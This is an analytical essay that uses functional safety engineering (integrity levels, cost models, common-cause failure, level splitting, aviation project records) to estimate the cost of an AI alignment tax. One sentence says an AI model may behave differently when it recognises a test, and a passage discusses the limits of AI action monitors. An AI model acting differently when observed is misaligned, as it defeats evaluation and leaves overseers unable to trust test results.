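# What functional safety engineering reveals about the real size of an alignment tax

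## What an alignment tax is and how safety engineers grade risk

An alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computing needed to build and run an AI system that does what its operators intend, plus any loss of performance, compared with a system built without that care. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, warns that the word "tax" can mislead because researchers count more than money.

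The aviation, rail, car, process and nuclear power industries have paid a comparable cost for decades. Much of it goes on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when it is needed. They grade each protective function by how dependable it has to be, and the grade determines how much redundant equipment, testing and documentation it gets. Their cost records could help estimate how large an alignment tax might be, but the two fields count slightly different things, and a percentage means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

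### The tax and its parts

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, who argued in a February 2017 Alignment Forum essay, *aligning adds time*, that safe AI would take longer to build. He compared two projects with the same discoveries and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer from start to finish, or two years longer, whichever was less.

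Most of the supporting cases came from safety engineering: space probes that nobody can repair after launch, hospital equipment, nuclear plants compared with coal plants, and some NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a careful team writes whole extra modules, waits longer for approvals, tests more deeply and passes up quick solutions that a careless team could use. It also has to over-build, because if it cannot tell beforehand which part will fail, as with the Space Shuttle's O-ring seals, it has to strengthen all of them. This is plausible, but it is based on analogy and general knowledge. Yudkowsky gave no project accounts, and the two figures are not comparable, since the hundredfold figure for NASA measures cost per line and the 50% figure for AI measures calendar time, each against a different baseline.

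The name came later, and Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which published the slides, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this tax applies only to alignment, meaning whether the system is trying to do the right thing. Competence, meaning whether it succeeds, has its own branch in Christiano's diagram. Functional safety is largely about whether equipment succeeds, so its cost overlaps with the alignment tax less than descriptions of the two suggest.

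In principle, an alignment tax can range from zero to all of a system's performance. With what LessWrong calls "No Tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With "Max Tax", alignment eliminates all performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. *The case for a negative alignment tax* extends the range below zero, to alignment work that makes a system better than its unaligned rival.

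Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, paying it can mean persuading individual developers to do so or helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it means either advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align.

A single figure for the alignment tax hides differences that matter to whoever bears it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated lost performance, development expense, and the time it takes to make a newly trained model aligned enough to deploy. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, made nearly the same distinctions by asking whether an aligned system can compete in the market on performance, cost and date. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting through software tools or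 machines, the tax needs a finer division into five parts.

Lost capability is whatever the system does worse, or no longer does at all. The AI laboratory papers from 2021 and 2022 that Wiktionary quotes use "alignment tax" mainly in this sense. Running cost recurs with every task, such as the computing for a second model that checks each action of the first. One-off development cost covers researchers' time, extra training and payment for human feedback. If a developer spends $10 million once on a safeguard and the system then performs a billion tasks, the safeguard costs one cent per task, and less as use grows, while a check that uses one cent of computing on every task costs the same per task at any volume.

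Delay is harder to quantify. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that firms may well wish afterwards that they had taken precautions, but beforehand they can more easily see the danger of a faster rival. The last part is human attention, the time people spend reading and approving what a system does. Yudkowsky foresaw this too. If major actions have to go through a person, that person limits how fast the whole system can work, and buying more computers does not help.

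### From a hazard to an integrity level

Safety engineers start from a particular hazard and work out how much protection it needs. *Functional Safety*, a university textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026), illustrates this with a tank that separates gas from liquid. In this example, about once a year, a control valve on the outlet closes when it should stay open. Pressure builds up and the tank may explode. Overpressure is tolerable only once in 1,000 years, so the protective equipment has to cut its frequency by a factor of 1,000.

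A mechanical relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 100 must come from a shutdown function, in which a sensor measures the pressure, a programmable controller compares it with a limit, and a valve closes the inlet. This function may therefore fail on at most one demand in 100. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the relief valve and the shutdown function are independent, so that a fault in one leaves the other working.

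The next step is to turn "one in 100" into a grade. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Chance of failing on demand (less than one demand a year) | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
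| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

One in 100 lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. The relief valve has no level because the standard does not cover purely mechanical equipment. SIL 4 is unusual. Some industries exclude it because they think building and operating anything that dependable is unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

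SIL 2 then determines how the engineers build the shutdown function. They must show that its probability of failure, calculated from sensor to valve, falls within the SIL 2 band. The sensors, the controller and the valves each need a minimum tolerance for hardware faults. The level also restricts the team's working methods, software tools and verification, more tightly at each step from SIL 1 to SIL 4. In a process plant, the team writes a specification with more than two dozen items, including the safe state, the response time, the interval between tests and the highest acceptable rate of false shutdowns. The owner then tests the function and records its failures for as long as the plant runs, typically 10 to 30 years.

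Adding another safety function can also increase protection, without a higher grade. In a fuller version of the example, the limit is once in 10,000 years, but the planned equipment reduces the frequency only to once in 833 years. Lundteigen adds a function that opens valves to a flare and may fail on one demand in 20. This function is only SIL 1, but it reduces the frequency to once in 16,667 years.

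Cars and aircraft have their own risk grades, which Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared for the US road safety regulator in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*. Under the car standard, ISO 26262, engineers score a hazard for severity (how bad the injuries would be, from 1 to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, from 1 to 4) and controllability (how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm, from 1 to 3). The standard's table for assigning levels is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that could kill in everyday driving and that few drivers could control scores 3 + 4 + 3 and gets ASIL D. If most drivers could still avoid a crash, controllability drops to 2 and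 the level to C.

DO-178C, aviation's guidance on software, assigns levels by the severity of a failure's effects, regardless of how likely the failure is. Software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe gets level A. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor effects, and E means no effect on safety. Van Eikema Hommes considered this approach reasonable for software, and more generally wherever nobody has a statistically valid failure probability. Because the schemes use different criteria, the car industry's ASIL D does not correspond directly to SIL 4 or to level A.

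### Random faults and design faults

As hardware wears out, sensors drift and valves stick. Nobody can predict exactly when one of these faults will occur, but engineers can estimate the rate from records. Redundancy is the natural remedy for such random faults. If a system has three pressure sensors and any two can trigger the shutdown, the shutdown still works when one sensor fails.

Design faults are mistakes in specification, design, installation or use. Lundteigen calls the failures they cause systematic failures. If the specification gives the wrong pressure limit, three sensors and three controllers will all apply the wrong limit, so the extra equipment gives no protection against the mistake. The remedy for design faults is assurance, which means the reviews, tests, analyses and records that keep mistakes out or find them before the plant starts up. Software does not wear out, so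 its faults are design faults, and most of the extra cost of safety software comes from assurance.

Failure probabilities capture design faults poorly, which is one reason the standards attach a list of working methods to each level, not just a number. Engineers do not fully trust the numbers for hardware either, because optimistic failure rates can make a flimsy design look adequate. IEC 61508 therefore requires a minimum amount of redundancy, and requires more for devices whose behaviour is harder to know.

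When 60 to 90% of a device's failures either lead to a safe state or are detected in time, the hardware required for a SIL 2 function depends on how well engineers understand the device. If it is simple and they know all the ways it can fail, the function may use a single device. If it is complex, as programmable controllers usually are, SIL 2 requires extra hardware so that the function still works after one fault. A single complex device does not qualify for any level if fewer than 60% of its failures are safe or detected in time.

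### Extra compared with what?

How much safety seems to add to a project's cost depends on the baseline. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary commercial team could write a piece of control software for $1 million. A disciplined team, with written requirements, reviews and thorough tests but no safety standard to meet, would spend $3.85 million. A version that meets the standard would cost $5 million. A manager in the disciplined firm would correctly report that safety made the project 30% more expensive, while a manager in the ordinary firm would correctly report that it made the project cost five times as much.

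Most of the difference between the two reports is the cost of general discipline, which a firm may already have for other reasons. Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, tried to work out how much discipline each SIL presupposes by comparing IEC 61508 with a separate standard that rates how well an organisation controls its software work, from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (continuously improving). They concluded that even SIL 1 needs level 2 in development, where a team plans its work and documents, controls and verifies what it produces. They proposed level 3 for SIL 3 and level 4 for SIL 4, but they postulated these two pairings rather than deriving them from the texts. If they are roughly right, a firm's overhead depends as much on its existing discipline as on the SIL it is aiming for.

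This problem is worse for AI because it is unclear what the unaligned alternative is, so the overhead of an AI safeguard can't be interpreted unless its baseline is stated. Yudkowsky's baseline was a project that takes every shortcut. Leike measured the delay from the pretrained model, the raw product of training on text. A company deciding whether to add a monitor would more likely compare it with the product it already sells. Training a model to follow instructions counts as a tax against Leike's baseline but adds no tax against the company's, since customers want it anyway.

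### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The worry that AI is too opaque to trust has a fairly close precedent. Until the 1980s, engineers built shutdown logic from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, according to Lundteigen, many professionals doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software was less transparent and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, it was too easy to change, and there was no accepted way to develop it. The first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998, and programmable safety controllers are now routine.

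Both of Christiano's responses played a part in this. Authorities can keep a product off the market or shut down a plant if the owner has no evidence that it is safe, which gives firms a strong reason to pay. A manufacturer can also certify a controller once and sell it to many plants, which reduces what each plant pays.

Grading may transfer to AI as well. An integrity level applies to one function, so a plant owner pays for SIL 3 only where the hazard calls for it. A company could similarly put strict checks on an agent's payments and deletions but let it read files freely. The overhead on the whole system would then be far below the overhead on the checked actions. Engineers also limit how much risk reduction they credit to a system that hasn't been properly assured. In the tank example, Lundteigen credits the plant's ordinary control system with at most a factor of 10, because nobody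 can argue that it is more dependable than the weakest acceptable safety function. By that rule, an AI monitor that caught 99% of harmful actions in its developer's own tests would still be credited with no more than a factor of 10 until someone had properly assured it.

The comparison is weakest for the probabilities in the SIL table. Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate from long records of similar valves in similar service, but developers replace AI models every few months and use them on tasks that no test covered. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Aviation's rule of grading by severity alone seems better suited to AI, at least until failure rates for agents are reliable.

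It is also unclear what would count as a failure. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as the result of a malfunction, meaning a departure from the design intent. Van Eikema Hommes objected that this definition can leave out unsafe interactions among components that all work as designed. An agent that very competently pursues a badly specified goal is one example. More redundancy would not help, and assurance would help only if someone could state the intent well enough to test against it.

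A shutdown function is separate from the process it protects. Apart from false shutdowns and pauses for testing, a gas separation tank separates as much gas with the function as without it. Alignment training, by contrast, changes the model itself, which is what the customer is paying for. Engineering records can therefore help estimate development cost, delay, running cost and perhaps human attention, but they are a poor guide to lost capability, which has to be measured directly on AI systems.

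## What cost models and reliability arithmetic predict

Engineers can estimate what safety will cost before a project has its own records. For software, where most of the extra money goes on assurance, they can use a cost model fitted to past projects. For redundant hardware, they can multiply failure probabilities. Both calculations are short enough to do by hand, but both can underestimate the cost of safety.

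### Effort, reliability and maturity

COCOMO II (short for "constructive cost model") predicts the effort of writing a program from its size and more than 20 other parameters. Benediktsson and colleagues looked at two of them, required reliability and process maturity, and held the rest constant:

effort = a × RELY × size^(b + 0.01 × PMAT)

Effort is in person-months, size is in thousands of lines of code excluding comments, and a and b depend on the other parameters. RELY, the reliability multiplier, is 0.82 for software whose failure would be a slight inconvenience, 1.0 for ordinary software, and 1.26 for software whose failure could endanger life. PMAT depends on how disciplined the firm's working methods are, as rated on the five-level Capability Maturity Model. It falls from 7.80 for firms in the lower half of level 1, the least disciplined, to zero for firms at level 5.

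RELY raises the cost of every program by the same percentage, but maturity matters more for larger programs because it changes the exponent on program size. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which presented an early version of the model, used the exponent to represent diseconomies of scale, the tendency of large software projects to cost more per line than small ones. A firm at the bottom of the maturity scale needs 20% more effort than a firm at the top to write 10,000 lines, 43% more for 100,000 lines and 71% more for a million.

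The table below applies the formula to a 100,000-line program. Each entry is a multiple of the effort a level 5 firm would need for ordinary software.

| Maturity of the firm | Ordinary software | Life-critical software |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lower half) | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| Level 2 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| Level 3 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Level 5 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

At any given maturity level, life-critical software costs 26% more than ordinary software. If an ordinary program costs a level 5 firm 1 unit, a life-critical program costs that firm 1.26 units, while an ordinary program costs a firm at the lowest maturity level 1.43. The level 5 firm therefore spends about 12% less to produce the safer program.

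### Does maturity make safety free?

Safety adds 26% to a level 5 firm's effort, compared with the 1.00 units the same firm would spend on ordinary software. The 12% comparison doesn't isolate this increase because it changes both the kind of software and the kind of firm. Greater maturity reduces the absolute increase from 0.37 to 0.26 units but doesn't eliminate it.

A better argument for the claim is that a safety standard might force a badly organised firm to improve methods it would never have improved otherwise. The firm's next life-critical program might then cost less than its last ordinary one, and it seems fair to give the standard some of the credit. But this can happen only once, and only to a firm that starts near the bottom. A firm that climbs from level 2 to level 5 would still spend about 2% more on the life-critical program than it used to spend on an ordinary one. For programs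 under about 19,000 lines, which include many safety functions, even the climb from the lowest level to the highest saves too little to offset the 26% that life-critical software adds. The formula also omits whatever the firm spent on improving, because it takes the firm's maturity as given.

Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, separated maturity from other influences in a sample of 161 projects and found that a rise of one maturity level can reduce effort by 4 to 11%. The formula gives a similar reduction for programs of between 10,000 and a million lines. This agreement is weaker support for the effect if the two results are not independent, and they may not be, because Clark had already studied the same COCOMO parameter in 1997, using 112 projects.

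Few firms seem to be in the favourable corner of the table anyway. Benediktsson and colleagues used data from trials of the separate 0-to-5 capability standard they had matched to the SILs. In projects where a failure could kill, which they treated as SIL 3 or 4, only 36% of the engineering processes reached level 3, their proposed minimum for SIL 3. About 42% fell at least two levels short of the minimum for their SIL. The sample had only 31 processes, and the firms had volunteered for the trials, so these figures don't describe the industry as a whole, but they suggest that writing life-critical software doesn't by itself make a firm mature.

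The 26% may also be too low. COCOMO II has a single rating for everything that could endanger life, so it cannot distinguish SIL 3 from SIL 4, and Benediktsson and colleagues thought the model was worth extending to include the levels. A separate paper by Benediktsson estimated that SIL 3 software takes about 1.7 times the effort of a product with no safety role, after allowing for the difficulty of verifying the code, according to Ganssle's *The Cost of Quality* (2012), a column for embedded systems engineers. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018) also points to steep differences between levels in aviation, giving 3 to 12 lines of code a day at level A and 8 to 20 at level B.

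Ganssle called another of the paper's results "stunning": at high maturity, a SIL 3 system takes no more effort than an ordinary product. But the ordinary product comes from a level 1 firm, so maturity and safety level again both differ. Ganssle also remarked that a dysfunctional company could improve its methods and keep making the same poor product for half the price. The size of the saving is also in doubt. With the maturity scores in the formula above, a firm would have to go from the lowest maturity level to the highest to cancel a multiplier of 1.7 on a program of about 900,000 lines.

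For a firm that is already well run, the models predict that life-critical software has a development overhead of between 26% and 70% over the firm's ordinary software. Claims of a negative alignment tax should also be measured against a well-run developer. If safety work makes an AI developer more efficient by improving its testing and documentation, the saving counts only if the developer wouldn't have made those improvements for commercial reasons.

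### What a second channel buys

Suppose that one channel, a complete set of sensor, controller and valve, fails on 1 demand in 100. If a redundant second channel has the same failure rate and is completely independent, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. Doubling the equipment would then make the function 100 times less likely to fail.

Real channels are never completely independent. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) warned in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a Norwegian handbook for the oil and gas industry, that uncritical calculation can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. The usual reason is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels together. A technician may miscalibrate every sensor on a tank in the same way, or sand in a pipe may wear out two similar valves at the same rate. During a fire at one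 facility, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. They all drew hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines.

The most widely used way to allow for this is the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that also take out its partner. With a beta of 5%, the calculation for the pair has two parts:

- Common cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009

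The pair therefore fails on about 6 demands in 10,000, which makes it 17 times less likely to fail than a single channel. More than four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from common causes. A third identical channel makes coincidental failures almost impossible but does not reduce the common-cause risk.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels: failures per 10,000 demands | Gain over one channel | Three channels: failures per 10,000 demands | Gain over one channel |
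|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100 times | 0.01 | 10,000 times |
| 5% | 5.9 | 17 times | 5.0 | 20 times |
| 15% | 15.7 | 6.4 times | 15.0 | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 20.6 | 4.8 times | 20.0 | 5.0 times |

The table slightly understates the benefit of the third channel, because the simple model assumes that every common cause disables all the channels at once. Some would leave one channel working, and the Norwegian method has correction factors for this. If half of the common causes left one channel working, three channels with a beta of 5% would fail on about 2.5 demands in 10,000, which is still 250 times as often as three independent channels.

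In the simple model, redundancy can improve on a single channel by at most a factor of 1/beta, which is 20 for a beta of 5%. More frequent testing does not raise this limit. *When Two Isn't Better Than One*, an engineering blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, shows that the common-cause term in the IEC 61508 formula for two channels in continuous use stays the same however often the owner tests. Testing only prevents hidden faults from building up in one channel and then the other. With a beta of 2% and no tests for 20 years, this build-up contributes more to the failure rate than common causes do if each channel has more than about one dangerous hidden failure per 10 million hours. For better channels, common causes contribute more, and separating the channels helps more than testing them more often.

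### How large is beta?

A lot depends on beta, but until recently the oil and gas industry had little data of its own and relied on nuclear figures and expert judgement. The nuclear industry led the early work on common-cause failures, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. The industry's data handbook had put beta at 5 to 7%, depending on the equipment. Their new values ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, with 15% for gas detectors, fire detectors and process sensors.

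This is enough to change an integrity level. In the example, the pair of channels meets SIL 3, which allows at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, as long as beta stays below about 9%. At 15% it meets only SIL 2. The owner still pays to buy two channels and maintain them for decades, but the function is one level below what the design calculation predicted.

The field figures are rough. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had many. The researchers also counted failures among similar devices anywhere on an installation, whether or not the devices backed each other up, so the rate for a particular redundant pair could be lower or higher. Still, the figure for every equipment group was higher than the handbook value, usually at least twice as high.

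Govardhan Rao (2026) describes the opposite error in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, arguing that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating beta often gives values that are too high, so firms add unnecessary equipment and complexity. This doesn't directly contradict the Norwegian results, which tested a handbook's values in a different industry. Underestimating beta is also expensive, because the owner gets less protection than it paid for.

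Govardhan Rao also found that most common-cause failures in railway records came from operation, while the checklist concentrates on design. If that holds elsewhere, some of the best remedies may be fairly cheap. Training technicians to avoid calibration errors costs much less than adding a third channel, and it reduces a risk that a third channel would not.

Redundancy also has a running cost. If either channel can shut the plant down, two channels will cause nearly twice as many false shutdowns as one. Requiring a signal from both would prevent most of these, but then a single failed channel would disable the protection. Plants therefore often use three channels and require a signal from any two, so the third may be worth buying even though it adds little safety.

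Redundancy helps less in software than in hardware such as valves, because copies of a program share every design fault, and even separately written versions can share mistakes. AI monitors are probably more like software in this respect. Suppose a company checks an agent's actions with two copies of one model. Each copy misses 1 harmful action in 100, and the second also misses half of the actions the first one misses. Together they would miss about 1 in 200, so the company would have doubled its computing bill for monitoring to halve its misses. A monitor built on a different model might share fewer blind spots, but the company would have to measure the overlap before counting on a larger gain.

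### Splitting a high level between parts

A firm can also reduce the cost of safety by designing the system so that fewer parts need the highest integrity level. The car standard, ISO 26262, lets engineers split a level between independent parts. They number the levels 0 for ordinary quality management and 1 to 4 for ASIL A to ASIL D. A part that can cause a hazard by itself must meet the hazard's full level. If several independent parts would all have to fail to cause the hazard, their numbers only need to add up to the hazard's number, so two ASIL B parts can together meet ASIL D.

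Adding levels stands in for multiplying probabilities. If each level made failures ten times rarer, two independent parts with two levels each would together make failures ten thousand times rarer, the same as one part with four levels. The rule therefore depends on independence as much as the calculation for two channels does.

Whether a split saves money depends on how quickly cost rises from level to level. In *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues compared two invented cost scales. On the first, the costs from ordinary quality management up to ASIL D are 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50, with the largest jump between ASIL B and C. On the second, they are 0, 20, 30, 45 and 55, with the largest jump from quality management to ASIL A. The table shows the cost of each way of splitting ASIL D between two parts on these two scales, on a scale that rises by the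 same amount at every level, and on one that rises tenfold from each ASIL to the next.

| Split of ASIL D | Equal steps (10 each) | Largest jump from B to C | Largest jump at A | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D + ordinary | 40 | 50 | 55 | 10,000 |
| C + A | 40 | 50 | 65 | 1,010 |
| B + B | 40 | 40 | 60 | 200 |

If cost rises by the same amount at each safety level, splitting a requirement between two parts doesn't change the total. If the largest increase is from B to C, two B parts are cheapest. If the largest increase is in reaching level A, it is better to build one part to the full level and leave the other ordinary. If each level costs ten times as much as the one below, two B parts together cost a fiftieth as much as a single D part.

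In real designs, one part often contributes to several hazards, so engineers can't choose each split separately. Azevedo and colleagues modelled the brakes for one wheel of an electric car, which can be slowed by an electromechanical brake or a motor. They assigned ASIL D to loss of braking and ASIL C to braking with the wrong force. The components could fail in 24 ways, and each failure could be assigned one of five levels. That gave about 60 million billion combinations, so they used a computer to find the cheapest valid ones.

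When the largest jump in cost was from B to C, the single cheapest allocation gave both the brake and the motor ASIL B against loss of braking. When the largest jump was at A, four allocations tied for cheapest, and each gave one of the two parts ASIL D and the other no safety level for that failure. The researchers then assumed that safety work costs five times as much on high-voltage parts as on programmable electronics, and three times as much on low-voltage parts. Under the first scale, the cheapest allocation changed again, moving the ASIL D requirement from the expensive motor to the low-voltage brake.

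The researchers didn't present these costs as real. They took the idea of a large jump from B to C from an online forum for safety engineers, and they called on each industry to work out plausible figures. The main result is that two teams could follow the same standard, meet the same safety requirement and build noticeably different brakes because they had guessed differently about costs. *Development Cost Optimization*, a chapter in a book on embedded systems, usefully adds a reliability check to the sum of the levels. Its method calculates the reliability of each possible split and picks the cheapest one that stays within a set limit.

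### Isolating the critical parts

Engineers seek the same saving inside a single computer by isolating critical code from ordinary code. The two often share a processor, and without isolation, a fault in the ordinary code could overwrite the critical code's memory or use up its processing time, so all of the code has to meet the higher safety level.

Suppose that 10,000 lines of a 100,000-line program are critical, and that critical code costs 1.7 times as much per line. Without isolation, the whole program costs 70% more. If isolation were perfect and free, the overhead would be 7%. The barrier has to be dependable too, and if it takes another 5,000 lines of critical code, the total overhead is about 16%. If half the program were critical, the overhead with the same barrier would be about 44%. Isolation is therefore most valuable when the critical part is small and easy to separate. An AI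 model is hard to divide because developers can't identify which part of a neural network handles payments. The barrier would probably have to be outside the model, in the software that controls which tools the model can use.

Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018), in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, estimated how much dividing safety requirements more finely within components might save. They extended the brake model to four wheels, with 24 components that could fail in 60 ways, and used the cost scale with the largest jump from B to C. When each component had to have a single level, as ISO 26262 expects, the cheapest allocation their search found cost 1,020 units. Setting a separate level for each way a component might fail cut this by 18%, to 840. With tenfold cost steps between levels, the saving was almost half. A supplier could offer such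 parts only if it could guarantee different levels for different failures, or partition a component internally well enough to keep the failures separate.

None of these figures includes the cost of proving that the parts are independent. Parker and colleagues accepted that this cost probably isn't negligible, but reasoned that it must be well below the savings because firms split levels to save money. That inference seems too quick, because firms may split levels when the saving is visible in the design budget and the analysis needed to justify the split is charged later to another budget. The evidence on beta also suggests that independence is easy to overestimate, at least in oil and gas plants. An 18% saving could disappear if the proof is laborious, and if the proof is wrong, the firm has built a less safe car.

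## What engineers and project records say each integrity level costs

In the cost models, life-critical software costs an already well-run firm 26 to 70% more to develop than ordinary software. Published figures from engineers, consultants and tool vendors range from 25% more to over ten times as much. Few of these figures come with project records, and much of the range arises because the sources use different baselines.

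### The published figures

Aviation has the most detailed numbers. In 2009 the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins estimated the cost of certifying future aircraft radios in a report that gives productivity figures for levels A to D. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used to host the report on its website but no longer does, so anyone who uses the figures depends on later copies. According to *What is the Development Effort?*, the engineering consultancy Solcept's guide to estimating such projects, some of the report's numbers come from "industry averages" of unknown origin.

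Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* estimates the extra cost of following aviation's software guidance at only 25 to 40%. The baseline is "medium-quality" financial or consumer software from a firm at level 2 or 3 of the Capability Maturity Model. The estimate draws on consulting work for more than 250 aviation projects, but Hilderman published no records from them, and the consultancy sells help with compliance.

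For cars, Solcept found an industry article on the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 that suggested planning multipliers from 1.5 at ASIL A to 10 or more at ASIL D. Solcept also collected a figure of $25 to $100 a line for aviation certification from Coverity, a vendor of code-checking tools. An article in the trade publication All About Industries, based on data from another tool vendor, Parasoft, put the Boeing 787's software at 6.5 million lines and $4 billion, or about $615 a line.

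| Figure | Type of source and date | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lines a day: 3–12 at level A, 8–20 at B, 15–40 at C, 25–64 at D | Manufacturer (Rockwell Collins), 2009; original no longer online | None (absolute rate) |
| Aviation: 2.0–2.9 times at level D, 4.4–6.4 times at level B | Consultant's calculation (Solcept) from the same 2009 report | Firm at maturity level 2 or 3 |
| Aviation: 25–40% extra | Consultant (Hilderman), undated | Firm at maturity level 2 or 3 |
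| Cars: 1.5–3 times at ASIL A, 2–4 at B, 5–8 at C, 10 or more at D | Industry article, 2018 or later | A "functional system", undefined |
| Several industries: 5 times at SIL 1–2, 7 times at SIL 3–4 | Consultant (Solcept), undated | Ordinary product development |
| Aviation certification: $25–100 a line | Tool vendor (Coverity), undated | None (absolute cost) |
| Boeing 787 software: about $615 a line | Tool vendor (Parasoft), undated | None (absolute cost) |

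### The same figures on one baseline

A reasonable common baseline is a disciplined team with no safety standard to meet. Solcept estimates that such a team already spends three times as much as an ordinary one.

Hilderman's range of 25 to 40% starts from roughly this baseline, but it doesn't match Hilderman's figures for the individual levels. In those figures, level D costs 15% more than the baseline and level C takes 35% more effort than level D, which makes level C about 55% more expensive than the baseline. Adding a further 10% for level B, which Solcept took from the same work, brings the total to 71%.

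Elsewhere Hilderman estimated that software at level B or ASIL D costs 5.7 times as much as basic development. Moving from basic to disciplined development accounts for a factor of 3.15, which leaves a factor of 1.8. The two estimates therefore agree closely when they share a baseline, but both come from the same consultant, so their agreement shows only that Hilderman was consistent.

The other estimates need some guesswork. Solcept judged that the "functional system" in the car article already cost twice as much as ordinary development, and that the Rockwell Collins baseline cost 2.5 times as much. With those guesses, the figures for the higher levels become:

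| Estimate | Multiple as published | Multiple of a disciplined team's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hilderman, level B | 1.25–1.4 (all levels) | 1.7 |
| Hilderman, level B or ASIL D | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Solcept, SIL 3–4 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Rockwell Collins, level B | 4.4–6.4 | 3.7–5.3 |
| Car industry article, ASIL D | 10 or more | 6.7 or more |

The published multiples differ by a factor of eight, but by a factor of four on a common baseline, so about half of the spread came from differing baselines. The lower estimates are close to the 1.7 that Benediktsson gave for SIL 3.

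The remaining disagreement is mostly about how steeply cost rises between levels, which no choice of baseline can resolve. Hilderman's steps make level B about 1.5 times as expensive as level D. The cost model in the Rockwell Collins report gives a ratio of 2.2, and the midpoints of that report's productivity ranges give 3.2.

The sources also disagree about how much more work level A takes than level B. Judging by the productivity ranges, a line of level A code takes about twice as long as a line of level B code. Hilderman considers the difference minor, because the extra reliability of a level A system has to come from redundant hardware. The guidance lends this some support, since it sets about two dozen objectives at level D and 62 at level C, but only 69 at level B and 71 at level A. However, a single objective can take a lot of work. Level A software also tends to do harder jobs, such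 as controlling the aircraft, so some of the extra time per line may come from the difficulty of the program rather than the standard.

### What finished projects cost

A Brazilian company's records of one level A project allow a check on these rates. From June 2013 to December 2017 it developed software for a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The planners used COCOMO II, and both the program and the effort turned out larger than they expected:

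| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| Effort (person-months) | 1,257 | 1,780 |
| Duration (months) | 30.6 | 54 |

The published error of about 40% is the overrun as a share of the estimate. As a share of the actual effort, it is 29%. The suggested explanation was that COCOMO II doesn't allow for the reviews, coverage checks and independent verification that level A requires, but that seems to explain at most a small part of the overrun. Correcting the program size raises the estimate to 1,559 person-months, which accounts for more than half of the overrun. The planners also left out the 14% that the model adds to effort for compressed schedules. Including it brings the estimate to 1,778 person-months, almost exactly the actual figure. Some of that close match is luck, since the project did not keep to the compressed schedule, but the case is still only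 weak evidence that COCOMO II underestimates safety work.

The cost of safety enters the model in more than one place. The planners used the 1.26 multiplier for life-critical reliability and another of 1.23 for the extensive documentation that level A requires. Together they add 55%, which is much closer to Hilderman's 71% than the 26% from reliability alone.

The project took 270,560 hours, or 1.6 hours per line. That is about five lines per eight-hour day, within the range of 3 to 12 that Rockwell Collins gave for level A. Verification had the largest team, with 55 people compared with 45 for coding, and 43 of the 71 objectives at level A concern verification. At $50 an hour, the rate Solcept uses for conversions, the software cost about $80 a line, which is within Coverity's range. At the same rate, the Boeing figure equals more than 12 hours per line, so it probably includes much more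 than writing and verifying code, or much higher hourly costs.

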